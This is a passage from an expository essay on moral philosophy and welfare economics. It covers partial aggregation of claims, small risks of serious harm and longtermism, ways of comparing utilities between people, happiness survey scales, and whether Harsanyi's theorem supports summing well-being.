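At first we should help the ten people on side B. Then one person with a mild harm joins side A, and a billion people with mild harms join side B. The new claim on side A counts because it competes only with severe and mild harms, so side A's total is now 106. The new claims on side B don't count because they compete with a death, so side B's total is still 105. We should now help side A, although side B gained a billion times as many people.

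Tomlin objects that equally strong claims should get equal weight, but here a mild harm counts on one side and not on the other. Even a somewhat worse harm, with strength 9, would count for nothing on side B. Respect for the dying person doesn't explain the result either. We were already prepared to let that person die for the sake of the ten, so it is hard to see how doing so becomes disrespectful when a billion more people would also benefit.

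We could instead compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side, so that equal claims get equal treatment. But Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew that can go either to 100 people facing mild harms, with claims totalling 600, or to ten people facing severe harms, with claims totalling 105. On this view, the crew should go to the hundred. Then they learn that someone in the same place as the hundred is dying, with a claim of 100. The mild harms no longer count next to that claim, but the severe harms do, and they outweigh the death by 105 to 100. On this view, the crew should now turn around and go to the ten, even though going to the hundred would also save the dying person.

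Tomlin tries two more complicated rules and finds that each can also make a group less worth saving when someone joins it. Under one of them, if any claim counts, so does every claim at least as strong. Suppose one person faces death, which has a weight of 100, and 18 others face mild harms with a weight of 6 each. The mild harms are irrelevant, so we save the dying person. Now suppose someone with a mild harm joins the dying person's side. That claim counts because the claims against it are equally mild, so the other 18 count too. The 18 then outweigh the dying person's side by 108 to 106, and we no longer save the dying person.

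Tomlin suspects that no such rule will work. If claims on different sides must meet different standards, equal claims will get unequal treatment. If all claims must meet the same standard, adding a person to a group can raise that standard and so count against the group.

### Comparing claims in stages

This reasoning assumes that a claim either counts throughout a choice or not at all. Victor Tadros, and later Aart van Gils together with Tomlin, developed "local" versions that drop this assumption. In these versions, a mild harm can count against a severe harm on the other side even if it does not count against a death there.

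Van Gils and Tomlin start with the strongest claim and weigh it against the opposing claims serious enough to count beside it. If those outweigh it, they move on to the strongest remaining claim, and so on. In Tomlin's first case, the ten severe harms outweigh the death, and then a billion mild harms easily outweigh one. In the lifeboat case, offsetting the death uses up nearly all the weight of the ten severe harms, and the hundred mild harms outweigh what is left, so the crew keeps going.

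Some people will think a local version of this view makes small harms matter too much. Frances Kamm imagined a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing someone's sore throat. On that version, the two lives balance each other, so the sore throat decides whom to save. Kamm thought the sore throat should not deprive the first person of an equal chance to live. Van Gils and Tomlin, among others, doubt Kamm's judgement.

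The philosopher Joe Horton raised a more serious problem in 2018. Suppose we can save one person from death (side A) or 1,000 people from mild harms (side B). We save the dying person. Now suppose 100 people facing severe harms join side A and ten such people join side B. Under the staged procedure, the ten severe harms outweigh the death, and then the 1,000 mild harms outweigh the 100 severe ones, by 6,000 to 1,050. So we switch to side B, even though ten times as many people facing severe harms joined side A.

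### Giving the dying person a veto

Steuwer agrees that we should compare claims in stages, starting with the strongest, but adds a veto. People with strong claims can insist that we ignore any type of claim that is irrelevant to theirs, if counting it would lead us not to save them. The dying person in Horton's case can therefore exclude the mild harms, and side A wins. In the lifeboat case, the mild harms are on the dying person's side, so that person has no reason to veto them.

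The veto also deals with the sore throat case. Steuwer defends the veto on the grounds that we owe a respectful justification to everyone we fail to save. We can tell a dying person that we are busy saving many others from paraplegia, but not that we are busy curing a sore throat.

But on Steuwer's version, adding equal claims to both sides can still reverse the crew's choice. Suppose one dying person and 100 people with mild harms are in the north, and eleven people with severe harms are in the south. Ten of the severe harms balance the death, the mild harms outweigh the eleventh, and the crew goes north. Then the crew learns of one more dying person in each place. The two new claims balance, but the dying person in the south can veto the mild harms, so these no longer outweigh the eleventh severe harm and the crew goes south.

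Steuwer accepts this result, arguing that we could not respectfully tell the person in the south that mild harms had made the difference. This is less strange than Tomlin's cases, because the new person in the south changes whom we would have to justify our choice to. But the crew would still turn around if the north had gained another mild harm as well, so a group can gain more than its rival and lose as a result.

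Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes a simpler rule. If one person's claim is much stronger than every claim that conflicts with it, we should satisfy it. Otherwise we should bring about the best outcome, which may be the one with the largest total. This rule gives sensible answers in both of Tomlin's cases. But suppose we are about to save one person from death instead of 1,000 people from mild harms, and someone facing a severe harm joins the thousand. The dying person's claim is then no longer much stronger than every conflicting claim, so all the mild harms count, and the rule implies that we should let the dying person die.

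### Horton's dilemma

Horton argued that every partial view faces a dilemma. Either a group can lose because it gained more than its rival, as above, or two groups that would each lose separately can win when combined. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, argues that partial views can avoid the first result, which would be unacceptable, and that the second, which they can't avoid, is not so bad.

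We can see why it is unavoidable by dividing Horton's case into smaller choices in two ways.

| | Side A | Side B | Which side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 1 death | 10 severe harms | B |
| | 100 severe harms | 1,000 mild harms | B |
| Second division | 1 death | 1,000 mild harms | A |
| | 100 severe harms | 10 severe harms | A |
| Everyone together | 1 death and 100 severe harms | 10 severe harms and 1,000 mild harms | ? |

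Side B wins both choices in the first division, and side A wins both in the second. Whichever side we help when everyone is together will have lost both choices in one of the divisions. So a partial view cannot satisfy the principle that a side that wins two separate choices must also win when they are combined.

Hart thinks we can give up this principle because we already know of exceptions. A football team with the better player in every position can still lose if the other team's players work better together. Claims can interact too, since a claim against death can stop lesser claims from counting. But not every exception is acceptable, so Hart also needs to explain why side A should win here.

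Hart's explanation is that we should match each claim with the closest relevant claims on the other side. We should therefore match the ten severe harms on side B with ten of the severe harms on side A, not with the death. These cancel out, leaving 90 severe harms and the death on side A. Nothing remains on side B that can count against a death, so side A wins. The rule also handles Tomlin's two cases. Hart adds that it is more respectful to tell people we could not save them from a severe harm because we were saving others from the same harm than because we were saving others from a much lesser one.

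Horton gave another example, in which one pair of buttons lets us save either the dying person or the ten with severe harms, and a second pair lets us save either the 100 with severe harms or the 1,000 with mild harms. If we treat these as two choices, we should save the ten and the thousand. If we treat them as one, perhaps we should save the dying person and the hundred. Horton objected that whom we save might then depend on whether our arms are long enough to press two buttons at once.

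Hart replies that arm length is irrelevant. We face two separate choices if we can press either button in each pair whatever we do with the other pair, but only one if the wiring forces us to save either everyone on side A or everyone on side B.

This removes the absurdity about arms, but it makes what we should do depend on options that we would not have chosen. With independent buttons, we have four combinations to choose from, and we should save side B. If the wiring removes two of the combinations that we would not have chosen, we should save side A instead. People who accept Voorhoeve's answer to the case with three options can probably accept this too, since that answer has the same implication.

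Some of these theories still rely on a sum in the background, which critics of summing might find unsatisfying. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) instead starts from Scanlon's idea that we must justify our actions to people as individuals. Zhang argues that this idea is enough to make the numbers count "without directly counting the numbers", and that it supports a partially aggregative criterion. If the argument succeeds, Scanlon's followers can let enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death without relying on a total loss that no individual could complain about.

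### Many tiny chances of death

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, asks what partial aggregation implies when, unlike in the cases so far, we don't know what will happen to each person. Suppose 100 Texans will certainly die unless we help them, and there is a one in ten thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. We can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. If we add up expected deaths, we should remove the risk, because that prevents 800 expected deaths and saving the Texans prevents 100. To apply partial aggregation, we first have to decide whether each New Yorker has a small claim, because the risk is small, or a claim against death.

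On the ex ante approach, we consider each named person's prospects. A one in ten thousand chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 0.01, which is far too small to count against a certain death, so we should save the Texans. On the ex post approach, we describe people by how things turn out for them. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of "the person who would die if not treated". We may not know who this will be, but we can still ask how likely it is that someone will fit the description. In our case, there is only a one in ten thousand chance that any New Yorkers will die, so most ex post views also favour the Texans.

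Curran uses this agreement to argue against longtermism, which recommends improving the prospects of people in the very far future because there may be so many of them. In Curran's example, a philanthropist can either save ten patients or fund AI security research that halves a one in a million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation. But it reduces both each person's risk of death and the chance that anyone dies in the catastrophe by only one in two million. On either approach, the claims of the people the research would protect seem too weak to count against the patients' claims.

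The two approaches conflict when we know that some people will die but not which ones. Suppose a lottery will choose 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either them or one Californian, Ted. On the ex ante approach we should save Ted, since each New Yorker has only a one in ten thousand chance of dying. Francis finds this plainly wrong, and gives a more extreme case in which the approach implies that we should save Ted's left hand instead of a trillion people chosen at random from a quintillion.

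Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante approach, replies that we also have reasons to promote well-being, and that these can outweigh Ted's claim. Francis answers that these reasons must not let headaches outweigh deaths, so we would need a partial view about them too. If that second view gave the right answers, we would not need the first.

Vaccines pose a problem for ex post views. Suppose a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, with a one in a million chance of killing each child. Vaccination may be in every child's interests beforehand, but the vaccine will almost certainly kill some children. Rüger defends an ex post rule that compares the strongest complaints we should expect against each option, whoever turns out to have them. Vaccinating would almost certainly give some child a complaint about dying, while not vaccinating would only give children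 complaints about the disease, so the rule seems to imply that we should not vaccinate.

Francis thinks this objection has force but does not settle the matter, and relies instead on three imagined lotteries, each with 100 million tickets. In each lottery, the holder of the winning ticket dies, and we can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger.

- Ted holds 99 million tickets. He will almost certainly die, and a broken finger does not count against that, so we should stop the lottery.
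- 99 million people hold one ticket each. It is just as likely that somebody will die, so an ex post view tells us to stop this lottery too.
- Bill holds one ticket and nobody else holds any. We may prevent the broken fingers, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk of killing a pedestrian.

On the ex post view, broken fingers therefore count against Bill's claim but not against 99 million identical claims, even though no one in the second lottery faces more risk than Bill does. Whether a claim is relevant then depends on the number of people, but the filter was supposed to compare claims one at a time.

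### Three kinds of strength

In Voorhoeve's principle, the strength of a claim determines how much the claim adds to the total, whether it can stop weaker claims from counting, and whether it still counts beside stronger ones. Francis avoids both objections by using a person's expected loss for the first two, and the size of the harm if it happens for the third.

Each New Yorker then adds only 0.01 to the total, but their claim still counts beside a Texan's because they might die. Eight million of these claims add up to 80,000, against 10,000 for the Texans, so we should save the New Yorkers. Ted's claim in the first lottery is strong enough to exclude the broken fingers, but no ticket holder's claim in the second is, so in the second we should prevent the broken fingers. Francis's view would also let Curran's philanthropist fund the research, because the 100 million claims would count and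 50 expected deaths outweigh ten.

Horton objects to any partial view with consequences like these. Suppose we can either stop someone from killing a randomly chosen Californian or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. On Francis's view, we should prevent the migraines if there are enough Texans, because each Californian faces only a tiny risk. But if we learned the victim's name before acting, we would have to save the victim, whoever it was. We can know this before the draw, so it seems odd that learning the name should change what we ought to do.

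Francis replies that a named victim has a powerful complaint that nobody has before the draw, and that we already treat the two cases differently. Making in-flight entertainment systems causes air pollution, which by a rough estimate might kill 100 to 330 people a year. Few of us think it obvious that production should stop. If the factories instead leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, stopping production would seem much more reasonable.

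Only the second half of this comparison helps Francis against a utilitarian. A utilitarian can also accept some pollution deaths if enough passengers enjoy their films, but should not care whether we know the victims' names. However, we may react more strongly to named victims because we can picture them, and that would not show that their deaths matter more.

Horton's argument also depends on how our choices at different times should fit together. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that partial aggregation conflicts with certain principles about choices over time even when there is no risk. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with the permission to put our own interests first, which Petra relied on when she paid for her own treatment instead of the stranger's.

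## Can different people's utilities be put on one scale?

When we gave a claim against death a strength of 100 and a claim against a headache 0.01, we assumed that we could measure different people's losses in the same unit. Almost every rule for weighing one person's gains against another's losses depends on the same assumption.

Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that each person's utilities come from a separate ranking, so people's choices do not provide a common unit for comparing utilities. Edgeworth looked for one in the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure, and later writers have looked elsewhere.

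### Giving everyone the same range

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, which treats everyone's range as equal. Peitler and Schlag start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and fix the weights by requiring that people be treated alike and that an extra option affect the ranking only if it is somebody's new best or worst option.

This exception causes a problem. Suppose Ann and Bob must choose between X and Y, and then someone adds a third option, Z, which is worse than X for both of them.

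| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| **Total after rescaling, without Z** | **1** | **1** | |
| Ann, rescaled with Z | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bob, rescaled with Z | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total after rescaling, with Z** | **1.5** | **1** | **0.5** |

Adding Z breaks the tie between X and Y in favor of X. Nobody has any reason to choose Z, but it doubles the range of Bob's utilities, so his preference for Y over X counts half as much. Ann could therefore get X chosen by proposing an option that is very bad for Bob.

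We could instead rescale over every possible outcome, as in Peitler and Schlag's second version of the rule, so that adding Z to the menu makes no difference. But then we have to decide what counts as possible, and two people who disagree about whether to include some horrible fate for Bob may rank X and Y differently. We also have to assume that the gap between the best and worst possible lives is the same size for everyone, which seems doubtful if Bob has an illness that would spoil even his best possible life.

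In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) report that Kenneth Arrow called the 0-to-1 rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because options like Z can change its ranking. They measure each person's range only over Pareto-efficient prospects. Z is not Pareto-efficient because X is better for both people, so both ranges stay at 10 and X and Y still tie.

This deals with Z but not with every option that nobody would seriously consider. Suppose W gives Ann 10.1 and Bob −10. W is efficient because Ann likes it slightly more than X. Bob's range is again 20, and X now beats Y by about 1.49 to 1. Under this rule, an option that is disastrous for Bob can still halve the weight of his other preferences, as long as Ann gains a little from it.

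### Asking who you would rather be

Harsanyi's impartial observer compares Ann's life with Bob's by imagining living each one. Someone who would rather be Ann with an apple than Bob with a strawberry has an extended preference, which is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. An observer who can also rank gambles over such lives has one scale for both Ann and Bob.

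This may sound confused, since Ann could not possibly be Bob. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, reply that we already understand similar beliefs. They use David Lewis's example of Heimson, a madman who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson is not Hume and still believe that he himself is Hume. If he can have that belief, he can also prefer being Hume, even if he knows that he isn't.

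A harder problem is that different observers may have different extended preferences. The observer we imagined earlier thinks that having a banana instead of a coconut makes more difference to Ann's life than to Bob's. Another observer might think the opposite and give Bob's utility the larger weight.

Harsanyi argued that everyone would have the same preferences between lives if the lives were described in enough detail. Our preferences have causes, such as our genes and upbringing, and he thought the descriptions should include them. If you prefer a life of adventure and I prefer a quiet life, on his view we would still have the same preference between living adventurously with an adventurer's history and tastes and living quietly with a quiet person's history and tastes.

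Broome objects that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In an example that Greaves and Lederman take from him, Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Olga can consider being a banker who loves money and had the upbringing that produces that love, and still prefer to be an academic. Her own upbringing still shapes how she judges the banker's life.

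We would then have to combine the observers' rankings. In a companion paper, *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman first consider the rule that one life is at least as good as another only if everyone agrees. A single person who thinks education is a curse would then stop us from saying that more education makes a life better. In any sizable country, almost no two lives would be comparable. But a theory of well-being should at least allow us to say that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave.

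A relative of Arrow's theorem limits other rules. Greaves and Lederman allow the combined ranking to leave some pairs of lives unranked, and they don't require the rule to handle every possible set of preferences. Even so, if the rule treats observers alike and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, along with a few other weak conditions, every observer can veto any comparison. They recommend giving up independence. We could, for example, rescale each observer's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them. But then we would need a common unit for the observers, whom we introduced to find a common unit for Ann and Bob.

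There is also a difficulty for people who think that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, even when all the observers agree. Suppose everyone thinks that Olga would make a happier banker than Neil, and that Neil would make a happier academic than Olga. Olga would still rather be an academic herself, and Neil would rather be a banker. If we respect both people's preferences about their own lives and everybody's shared judgements, we get a circle:

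- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone agrees.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because everyone agrees.

We could break the circle by requiring observers who imagine being Neil to accept Neil's own ranking of his possible lives. Olga would then have to prefer being Neil the banker to being Neil the academic, although she doesn't much like money even when she imagines being someone who loves it. Greaves and Lederman see no good reason why rationality should require this. They conclude that people who define well-being by preferences should not rely on extended preferences to compare different lives. A hedonist can avoid the problem, because on that view Neil is better off as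 a banker only if he would feel better.

### A unit that works for everyone

Caradonna and Raines use only people's ordinary preferences, and they begin with money. Suppose Ann's utility is her income in pounds plus a number that depends on how much parkland the town has, and Bob's utility has the same form with different numbers for the parkland. An extra pound then always raises either person's utility by 1, however rich they are and however much parkland there is. If a new park adds 40 to Ann's utility and 30 to Bob's, it is worth 40 pounds to her and 30 to him, and we can compare the numbers because both are in pounds.

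They generalise this from money to any family of transfers, which is a way of changing the state of the world by any chosen amount. A transfer of zero must change nothing, and a transfer of 2 followed by one of 3 must have the same effect as a transfer of 5. People's utilities are comparable if one family of transfers raises everybody's utility by the same number, whatever the starting state. For example, if doubling everything that everyone consumes always adds 1 to Ann's utility and 1 to Bob's, then a doubling is their common unit.

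A common unit might not exist. Suppose a town is planting a public orchard. An extra apple tree adds 2 to Ann's utility and 1 to Bob's, and an extra pear tree adds 1 to Ann's and 3 to Bob's. Adding 0.4 apple trees and 0.2 pear trees raises Ann's utility by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and Bob's by 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so this mixture is a common unit for them. Now suppose Cat gains 1 from either kind of tree. The mixture raises her utility by only 0.6, and no other mixture raises all three utilities by the same positive amount, so the three have no common unit.

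Caradonna and Raines turn this into a general test. For each person, they list how fast utility rises as each feature of the state increases. This list is called the gradient. Ann's is (2, 1), Bob's is (1, 3) and Cat's is (1, 1). There is no common unit if we can multiply the gradients by numbers that add up to 1, some of them perhaps negative, and add the results to get (0, 0). Here −1, −0.5 and 2.5 do this. Under a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when this is impossible in every state. The test applies to the utilities as given, so multiplying Cat's by 5/3 would make the three pass. But if two people want exactly opposite things, no rescaling will help, because no transfer benefits them both.

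If people's utilities pass the test, we can add them up, by the theorem that comparable units lead to a sum. But if we know only people's preferences, several units may work, and they can lead to different sums. In the orchard, we could use either an apple tree or a pear tree as the unit for Ann and Bob.

| | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If an apple tree is the unit** | | | |
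| One more apple tree | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One more pear tree | 0.5 | 3 | **3.5** |
| **If a pear tree is the unit** | | | |
| One more apple tree | 2 | 0.33 | **2.33** |
| One more pear tree | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both scales represent the same preferences, and each has a common unit, but total utility is higher with a pear tree on the first scale and with an apple tree on the second. If we count a tree as worth the same to Ann and Bob, the person who cares less about that tree than about the other one gets more weight. Bob cares less about apple trees, so the difference in his utility between a pear tree and an apple tree is three times as large when the unit is one apple tree as when it is one pear tree.

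The same thing happens with gambles. Suppose society must choose a gamble over sums of money. Everyone prefers more money to less, but people differ in how much they like the sums in the middle. Caradonna and Raines show that three well-known rules all add up comparable utilities, but each uses a different unit.

| Rule | What counts as the same gain for everyone |
|---|---|
| Harsanyi's weighted sum | Moving a fixed amount of probability from some prizes to others, in a way that everyone likes |
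| Relative utilitarianism | Moving a fixed amount of probability from the lowest prize to the highest |
| Nash product (multiply people's gains over the lowest prize) | Raising the chance of every prize except the lowest by the same proportion |

For example, suppose a prize of 50 pounds has utility 0.8 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob, on scales where nothing is 0 and 100 pounds is 1. If our unit is a shift in probability from nothing to 100 pounds, Ann and Bob have equal weights. If it is the same shift from nothing to 50 pounds, Ann gains only 0.8 as much on her scale and Bob only 0.5 as much on his. To make these gains equal, we must multiply her utilities by 1.25 and his by 2. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and choosing them amounts to choosing which gains to count as equal.

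The Nash product ranks gambles in the same way as the sum of the logarithms of people's expected gains over the lowest prize. If we double the chance of every prize except the lowest, we double each person's expected gain, which adds the same number to everyone's logarithm. If people's preferences are varied enough, every common unit is one of the kinds in the table or a mixture of them.

The choice of unit can matter for policy. In one of Caradonna and Raines's examples, three households spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their incomes on the first of two goods, and the third household has twice the income of the others. A government can get the same revenue by raising the price of either good. If we measure each household's loss in money at fixed reference prices, the losses add up to 1.55 for the first good and 1.31 for the second, so we should raise the price of the second. But these money measures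 fail the test for a common unit. If our unit is a proportional increase in consumption, the utilities pass the test and the losses add up to 0.65 and 0.88, so we should raise the price of the first good. The richer household spends most of its income on that good, and its losses count for less when we measure them in proportion to what it has.

So the theory can show that some sums make no sense, and that two people's numbers can share a unit without anyone knowing what is in their minds. It does not show that the unit does everyone the same amount of good. In the first example, a pound would add 1 to both Ann's and Bob's utilities even if Ann were a millionaire and Bob were struggling to pay the rent. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their utilities measure what people feel, and they say that choosing between several valid units takes further economic or moral considerations.

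### Trading years and trading people

Health economists have to compare treatments for different patients, and they often measure the benefits in years of life in full health. The time trade-off method converts years in worse health into this unit. Suppose we ask Ann, who has migraines, how many years in full health would be as good for her as ten years with migraines. If she says eight, a year with migraines counts as 0.8. If Bob says six for his back pain, a year with back pain counts as 0.6. Curing Ann for ten years is then worth two healthy years, and curing Bob for the same period is worth four.

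This method sets being dead at 0 and a year in full health at 1 on everyone's scale. Unlike the worst and best options on a menu, these points don't move when someone proposes a new option. But Ann and Bob each compare only their own possible lives when they answer the question. Suppose Ann has a happy family and a job she loves, Bob is lonely, and a healthy year is worth three times as much to her as to him. Two healthy years for her are then worth more than four for him, but the difference in what a healthy year is worth to them wouldn't change either person's answer.

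Many people would still want to treat a healthy year as equally valuable for Ann and Bob, because they don't think a health service should give lonely patients less. That is a good reason to use the unit, but it is based on fairness, not on a measurement of how much good a healthy year does each of them.

The answers also depend on how much people care about the future. Suppose a year with migraines really is 0.8 as good for Ann as a healthy one, but she cares 10% less about each year than about the one before. She will accept about seven healthy years in place of ten with migraines, rather than eight, because the years she gives up come at the end. We would record 0.7 and overestimate how bad her migraines are.

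In a person trade-off, we ask someone to compare benefits to different people, for example how many people we would have to cure of migraines to do as much good as curing ten people of paralysis. The answer gives an exchange rate between patients, so we no longer have to assume that a healthy year is worth the same to everyone. But the rate depends on how the respondent compares strangers' lives, and different respondents will give different answers. If we average the answers, we are again combining the judgements of observers who disagree.

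Answers can also reflect both the size of a benefit and a view about who should get it. Suppose a mild condition takes away 0.1 of a healthy year and a severe one takes away 0.5. Someone who cares only about the total should treat five mild cures as equal to one severe cure. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might require eight. If we use 8 to 1 to measure the benefits and add them up, our total includes that priority as well as the size of the benefits. Someone who thinks no number of mild cures could outweigh a severe one cannot give a ratio.

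### Asking people how happy they are

Surveys often ask people how happy or satisfied they are, and researchers compare the average answers. To put everyone on one scale this way, we need to know whether the steps on the scale are equal and whether different people use it in the same way.

Suppose a survey offers the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", which we score as 1, 2 and 3. In one town, everybody is pretty happy. In another, 45% are not too happy and 55% are very happy. The averages are 2 and 2.1, so the second town seems happier. But if we score "pretty happy" as 2.2, the first town seems happier, and nothing in the answers shows that 2 is a better score than 2.2.

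Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this problem is nearly universal. Each answer covers a range of happiness, so we have to make an assumption about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Researchers often assume a bell curve. Under that assumption, we can reverse which of two groups has the higher average by stretching one end of the scale, unless the groups have exactly the same variance. In an earlier version of the paper, Bond and Lang found that assuming a stretched curve instead of a bell curve changes the answer to whether men have become happier relative to women.

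*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* covers nine well-known findings, including that happiness is U-shaped over life and that disability affects it. None of them holds without some assumption about how happiness is distributed.

Whether we should worry depends on how far people's scales depart from equal steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people in the United States and Britain to place the answers from 0 to 10 on a line, with distances showing how they had understood the scale. They measured departures from equal spacing with an index that runs from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step takes up the whole scale. The average was about 0.17 among the 883 people who passed their checks. In our example, the towns swap ranks once "pretty happy" scores more than 2.1, which is only 0.1 on this index.

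Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. With a plausible amount of uneven spacing, they could reverse the sign of about 25% of the results. With any spacing allowed, they could reverse about 60%. So most findings about whether something makes people happier are fairly reliable, but the sizes of the effects are much less so. For example, the extra income needed to make up for losing a job varied a lot under plausible spacings. We need to know these sizes to add up gains and losses.

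People may also use the same scale differently, so Ann's 70 out of 100 might mean the same as Bob's 80. To test this, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 people in the United States to rate short descriptions of situations and things that were the same for everyone, such as the darkness of a circle. They could describe each person's use of the scale fairly well with two numbers, one for how high the person's answers tend to be and one for how widely they spread.

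The first number corresponds to the zero on a person's scale and the second to the unit. Suppose Ann rates three circles as 40, 50 and 60, and Bob rates the same circles as 30, 50 and 70, spreading his answers twice as widely. If a policy raises Ann's reported happiness by 10 points and Bob's by 15, Bob seems to gain more, but he gains only 7.5 points on Ann's scale. If Bob had instead rated every circle 10 points higher than Ann, we could ignore the difference when adding up gains.

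Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in how people use scales is common to all kinds of questions. Differences in the spread of people's answers were also mostly stable when they tested people again about seven weeks later. Correcting for scale use and random errors reduced the variation between people in reported well-being by more than half, so a lot of the apparent inequality in happiness may come from how people answer. The correction hardly changed which groups were more satisfied with their lives, but it changed some results about anxiety.

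Some people also simplify the life satisfaction scale by using only a few round answers, which Barrington-Leigh (2024) found is more common among people with less education. This habit helps explain why education has seemed to do little for life satisfaction once researchers take income into account, and it has led them to underestimate how much income affects life satisfaction.

These corrections work best if people use the scale for happiness the same way they use it for circles, but the remaining two fifths of the variation in scale use suggests that they only partly do. Descriptions of situations are closer to happiness than circles are, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives and so rate different situations. Even a perfect correction would not tell us whether Ann and Bob have the same range of feeling. The scale runs from the "lowest level possible" to the "highest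 level possible", and if Ann can feel much more than Bob can, the same point on it may mean more happiness for her. We can't check this as we would with circles, whose darkness people agree about, because nobody can show Ann and Bob the same happiness and ask them to rate it.

### Finding a unit or choosing one

Happiness surveys come closest to giving us a common unit. If well-being is a feeling, there may be a fact about how Ann's and Bob's feelings compare, and better questions can bring us nearer to it. We can also check some of the assumptions, as Benjamin and colleagues did with their circles. Edgeworth's noticeable steps were another attempt to find a common unit of feeling. Extended preferences could also provide a unit if all well-informed people agreed about whom they would rather be, but the case of Olga and Neil shows why we shouldn't expect such agreement.

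Relative utilitarianism treats everyone's range of utility as equal, and the time trade-off treats a healthy year as worth the same to everyone. Both are choices of unit, and no evidence about Ann and Bob could show that they are mistaken. In the person trade-off, members of the public choose the unit. With Caradonna and Raines's theory, we can discover that a particular group has no common unit, but if it has several, someone still has to pick one.

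The choice of unit is less arbitrary if we can limit the options. In the orchard, whatever mixture of extra apple and pear trees we use as the unit, one of Bob's original units is worth between one third and two of Ann's. A plan that takes 1 unit from Ann and gives Bob 4 therefore raises the total whichever mixture we use. If it gives Bob only 2, the answer depends on the mixture, and someone has to defend the choice.

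## Does Harsanyi's theorem show that well-being should be summed?

Even with a common unit for Ann's and Bob's utilities, we need to know what the numbers measure. Harsanyi proved that a social ranking must follow a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities if it obeys expected utility theory and respects the ex ante Pareto principle. Those utilities represent how people rank risky prospects. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, so they need a further argument that these utilities measure it. Some critics also reject the theorem's premises.

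### Utility and amounts of well-being

Sen raised the first objection in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark developed it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Suppose everybody's utility is the square root of their well-being, and two people's levels of well-being could be either (5, 5) or (10, 0). Total well-being is 10 in both outcomes, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so Harsanyi's sum favours the first.

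All of Harsanyi's premises can hold in this example even though the ranking is prioritarian. If utility were instead the square of well-being, total utility would be 100 for (10, 0) and 50 for (5, 5), so we would have to favour the unequal distribution.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that the theorem does not support utilitarianism by itself, but they think it still matters because it ties our attitude to inequality to our attitude to risk. If utility is the square root of well-being, an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth the same to Ann as 2.5 for certain, since √2.5 is half of √10. The distribution (10, 0) is then exactly as good overall as (2.5, 2.5). So if we accept the premises and think that Ann should be cautious with her own well-being, we can't count (10, 0) as equal to (5, 5).

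Harsanyi never accepted the objection. Sen had written that we need not mean von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers whenever we talk about welfare. Harsanyi replied, in a passage Greaves quotes, that Sen would have society maximise a weighted sum of these numbers, just as a utilitarian does, while refusing to call them welfare. He called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He was right that the name makes no difference to which outcome we choose. But the classical utilitarians thought the well-being distributions (5, 5) and (10, 0) equally good, and the theorem does not prove this because it allows the summed numbers to be square roots of well-being.

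### Bernoulli's hypothesis

One way to close the gap is to add a premise about risk. Bernoulli's hypothesis, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, is that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives them at least as much expected well-being. If the hypothesis is true, well-being and utility differ only in their zero and their unit, so Harsanyi's sum is a sum of well-being.

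Broome acknowledged that the hypothesis is hard to believe at first sight. Suppose Ann will live for 40 more happy years, and a treatment would give her an even chance of 80 happy years or immediate death. If 80 years contain twice as much well-being as 40, the hypothesis implies that the treatment is just as good for her as refusing it, and better if the chance of success rises to 51%. Yet most of us would advise her to refuse.

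A defender can answer that later years may add less well-being than earlier ones, which would make 80 years less than twice as good as 40. That would explain our advice without assuming that we are cautious about well-being itself. But this answer also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because we could explain away any reluctance to gamble in the same way.

We can also argue for the hypothesis less directly. Adding anonymity to Harsanyi's premises, as we did to make the weights equal, puts everybody on the same utility scale.

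So there must be one correct attitude to risks with well-being, the same for Ann as for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do not find this credible, but they suggest that if everyone must share an attitude, neutrality stands out because it lies symmetrically between caution and recklessness. This is a weak reason on its own, since mild caution shared by everyone would fit the premises equally well.

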